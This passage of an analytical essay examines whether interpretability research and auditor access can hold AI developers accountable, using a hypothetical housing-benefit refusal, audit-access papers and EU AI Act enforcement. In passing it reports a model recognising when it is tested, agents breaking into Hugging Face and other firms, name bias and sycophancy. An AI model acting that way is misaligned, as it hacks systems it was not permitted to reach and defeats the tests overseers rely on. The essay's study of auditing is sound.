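Two explanations could help the applicant appeal, and neither requires anyone to look inside the model. If the agency told her that it had counted €1,900 a month from her old job, she could probably win. It could also give her a counterfactual, such as that she would have qualified with an income below €1,200. She has no income, so she would realise that the agency had the wrong figure.

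The circuit might be more useful to her lawyer, since it suggests that the model also misread other files in which an old payslip comes before a newer document. The lawyer could then ask a court to make the agency search for those files. But an expert could confirm the pattern by submitting test applications that differ only in the order of the documents, and a judge would probably find that easier to follow than a diagram of attention heads.

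The regulator mainly wants to know how many people the agency wrongly refused. Say that 4,000 applications contain an outdated payslip, the model misreads 60% of them, and officials catch a quarter of the mistakes. The agency then wrongly refuses 1,800 people. Only the 60% depends on the model, and the regulator could measure it from the model's outputs. The other two figures depend on the applicants' paperwork and the officials' diligence.

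Examining the model's internals would matter more if the agency's stated reason were false. If the applicant's surname had influenced the benefits model without appearing in its explanation, as names did with Claude 4 Sonnet in the hiring tests, nobody could tell from a letter about her income. Somebody who suspected it could still run her application several times under different surnames. Outsiders would gain most from internals when they don't know which details to vary.

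### Research that people can act on

Some interpretability researchers have begun to ask who could use their findings. In a May 2026 paper, Orgad and colleagues call research actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for purposes outside interpretability. In a checklist, they ask researchers to define a goal, identify an audience, propose concrete actions, test them in realistic settings, and judge the results by practical measures. They want the research's value for policy to depend on whether regulators and safety teams can use it, rather than on how much it reveals to "a handful of researchers staring at neuron visualizations".

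Reviews from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at the International Conference on Machine Learning suggest that the field has far to go. For 21.8% of the papers submitted, at least one reviewer said the work was not actionable enough, even though the researchers had chosen a workshop on that subject. The figure is a rough measure, since a single reviewer's complaint was enough for a paper to count, and reviewers who had the same doubt may not have written it down. A paper could also satisfy every reviewer by helping only developers.

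Orgad and colleagues list five audiences, with an example of what each might do:

- AI developers and researchers could choose better training data or remove a behaviour.
- Engineers who deploy a model could find out why it fails in their application.
- Domain experts, such as clinicians, could check its reasoning.
- End users could decide whether to trust an output or override it.
- Policymakers and auditors could enforce the rules.

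People who are affected by a model but don't use it are missing from the checklist. The woman who applied for housing support is not an end user, because the agency runs the model and she can't override its output. Orgad and colleagues do mention research that tells people what to change to get a different result, such as earning more to qualify for a loan, but they treat it as a separate field. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it means a team could complete the whole checklist without considering her. Telling her what to change also wouldn't help if the agency had made the mistake.

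Critics also point out that most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, so outside auditors and academics can generally use them only on open models. Yet researchers often justify the work by the dangers of the most powerful models, whose weights are usually secret.

### The company as subject and witness

When Anthropic investigated its own models' break-ins, it was both the subject of the inquiry and the main source of evidence. The same is true of any company that examines a closed model with tools outsiders can't run. The company's account may be entirely honest, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether it is selective.

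Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the freedom to retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, the documentation and the company's own test results. As of January 2024, they wrote, companies mostly evaluated their private models themselves and chose what to disclose. The outside auditors they knew of had been given little beyond black-box access. Several of these researchers work on AI safety, and they presented the paper at FAccT, so the two communities have a shared interest in better access for auditors.

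Part of their case is that black-box tests easily miss rare failures. If a model fails badly in a share q of cases, the probability that n random tests reveal at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a model fails once in 100,000 cases, an auditor who runs 10,000 tests has less than a 10% chance of finding a failure, and would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance. White-box access lets the auditor search more efficiently by calculating which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to see whether harmful abilities that its developer suppressed come back.

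Casper and colleagues are less convincing about what interpretability could prove. They discuss sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. They argue that if no classifier could tell from the model's internals whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, this would be better evidence that the model doesn't pander to users' politics than any number of sample conversations. That is true in principle, but a classifier may also fail because it is poor. And a capable model will nearly always represent what a user has just said about their politics, whether or not it changes its answers to suit them.

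Outside-the-box access would be the most useful kind for investigating many of the harms that sociotechnical critics describe, such as the hospital software's bias. An auditor of the housing agency, for example, would learn a lot from the agency's instructions to the model and its records of how often officials overruled the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, which works with any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper also says that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. That is doubtful for a model that can recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could, but it is a safer assumption for ordinary failures, such as misreading a payslip. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since *From Transparency to Accountability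 and Back* also asks when auditors need more access.

Companies worry that auditors would leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose safeguards that other industries already use. Auditors could work on the company's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites, or sign confidentiality agreements like those in finance. They could also run their analyses remotely on the company's computers, without receiving the model's weights.

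The National Deep Inference Fabric, the government-funded project at Northeastern University, already offers something similar. It runs large open models on its own computers, and researchers elsewhere send it experiments that read or change the models' activations. Few universities can afford to run such models, so the service solves the problem of cost, but it doesn't address secrecy because the models' weights are already public. A frontier lab could build the same kind of service for a closed model. Casper and colleagues warn, though, that some answers might let a user reconstruct the weights, so somebody would have to settle disputes over what an auditor may ask. They also expect companies to limit access unless the law requires them to provide it.

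### Checking the findings themselves

An auditor with full access could still reach the wrong conclusion. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare directly. Other researchers have argued that several different circuits can match a model's behaviour equally well. In a dispute over housing support, the agency's expert and the applicant's could therefore each present a credible circuit and draw opposite conclusions.

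Lan and colleagues propose a way to audit interpretability findings. Researchers would post replications, failures and criticisms on a shared platform at any time, including results too small for a paper. They would turn the lessons into guidelines that professional auditors could use. Software would also record which claims depend on which experiments, and warn everyone following a claim if an assumption behind it turned out to be false.

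Some of the guidelines are already clear. Researchers should test an explanation on randomly chosen examples and not only on favourable ones, and should run their method on a scrambled network to check that it no longer finds anything. An auditor can also check that a circuit has no superfluous parts. If F measures how far a circuit C departs from the behaviour of the whole model M, then for every component k in the circuit,

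F(M, C without k) > F(M, C).

Removing any part of the circuit should make it a worse match. If an expert's diagram of the housing model contained a head that failed this test, the other side could fairly ask why it was included.

The proposal would make the field's claims more useful as evidence, but it is at an early stage. Lan and colleagues say they have not yet gathered users for the platform, and they leave open who would govern the guidelines and how regulators would enforce them. They also expect exhaustive tests of frontier models to cost too much. Six of the seven researchers list an affiliation with Martian, an AI startup that works on interpretability and would benefit if customers trusted the field more.

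The proposed platform would audit findings rather than companies, which limits what it could do for accountability. If Anthropic publishes a circuit from a closed Claude model, outsiders can criticise the reasoning but can't repeat the experiment. Even a good system for checking findings would still need access to the models that matter most to regulators.

### What EU regulators can now demand

The European Union has gone further than most of these proposals. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose AI models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can request documents, gain access to models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

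*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code, and the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". That would let an evaluator read activations and change them while the model runs, which research on circuits requires. Evaluators can be given as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require a company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators looked at.

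It may also appoint outside experts. It must consider any contracts they have had with the company under evaluation, or with other providers, over at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. This would count against Goodfire, which now has researchers inside OpenAI. The rule would also shrink the pool of candidates, because many people who can trace a circuit in a large model work for or with a lab.

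So far, the publicly reported steps have relied on documents. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was still studying OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies about agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Formal investigations could open this month. Documents are a sensible place to start and may be enough to show that a company neglected its own safeguards.

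Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people, about a tenth of the number of nuclear inspectors that Casper and colleagues mention. If the unit has to rely on a lab's own tools and explanations to interpret the activations it obtains, the company will again be the main source of evidence about its own models.

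### Access without consequences

Critics can reply that none of this access holds the companies to account unless somebody can impose consequences. METR could criticise Anthropic's risk report, for example, but it has no authority to make the company change anything. Dhar and colleagues similarly argue that individuals often receive enough information to comply with a decision but not enough to challenge it. Better explanations could make this worse if they made an unfair decision look carefully considered. Participation has the same weakness if it leaves the important decisions unchanged, as Vertesi and colleagues fear.

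The rejoinder is much weaker against the European Commission, which can fine a company and, in urgent cases, keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. A company facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and its experts will look for flaws in them. A regulator that can run its own experiments can better defend its findings than one that has to rely on the company's experiments.

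But the Commission's powers do little for the woman who applied for housing support. Suppose she lives in the EU and a contractor built the agency's system on a frontier lab's model. Anyone can use the AI Office's complaint tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. However, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, explains that the complaint must concern a system the Office supervises directly, mainly one built by the same company as the underlying model. The contractor's system would probably not qualify. A separate channel takes complaints about the model itself, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes it as being for businesses that build on such models. The contractor could use it but has little reason to do so on her behalf.

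The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would help more, because they cover systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. But Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments has postponed those rules until December 2, 2027. European data protection law already gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, but that right mainly applies when no human is really involved, so the agency could argue that an official made the decision.

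The applicant's best hope is probably an ordinary appeal to a tribunal that can order the agency to pay her. The tribunal would need the payslip, the employer's letter and the figure the agency used. It would need evidence from inside the model only if the agency's stated reason was false and nobody could show this by testing altered applications.
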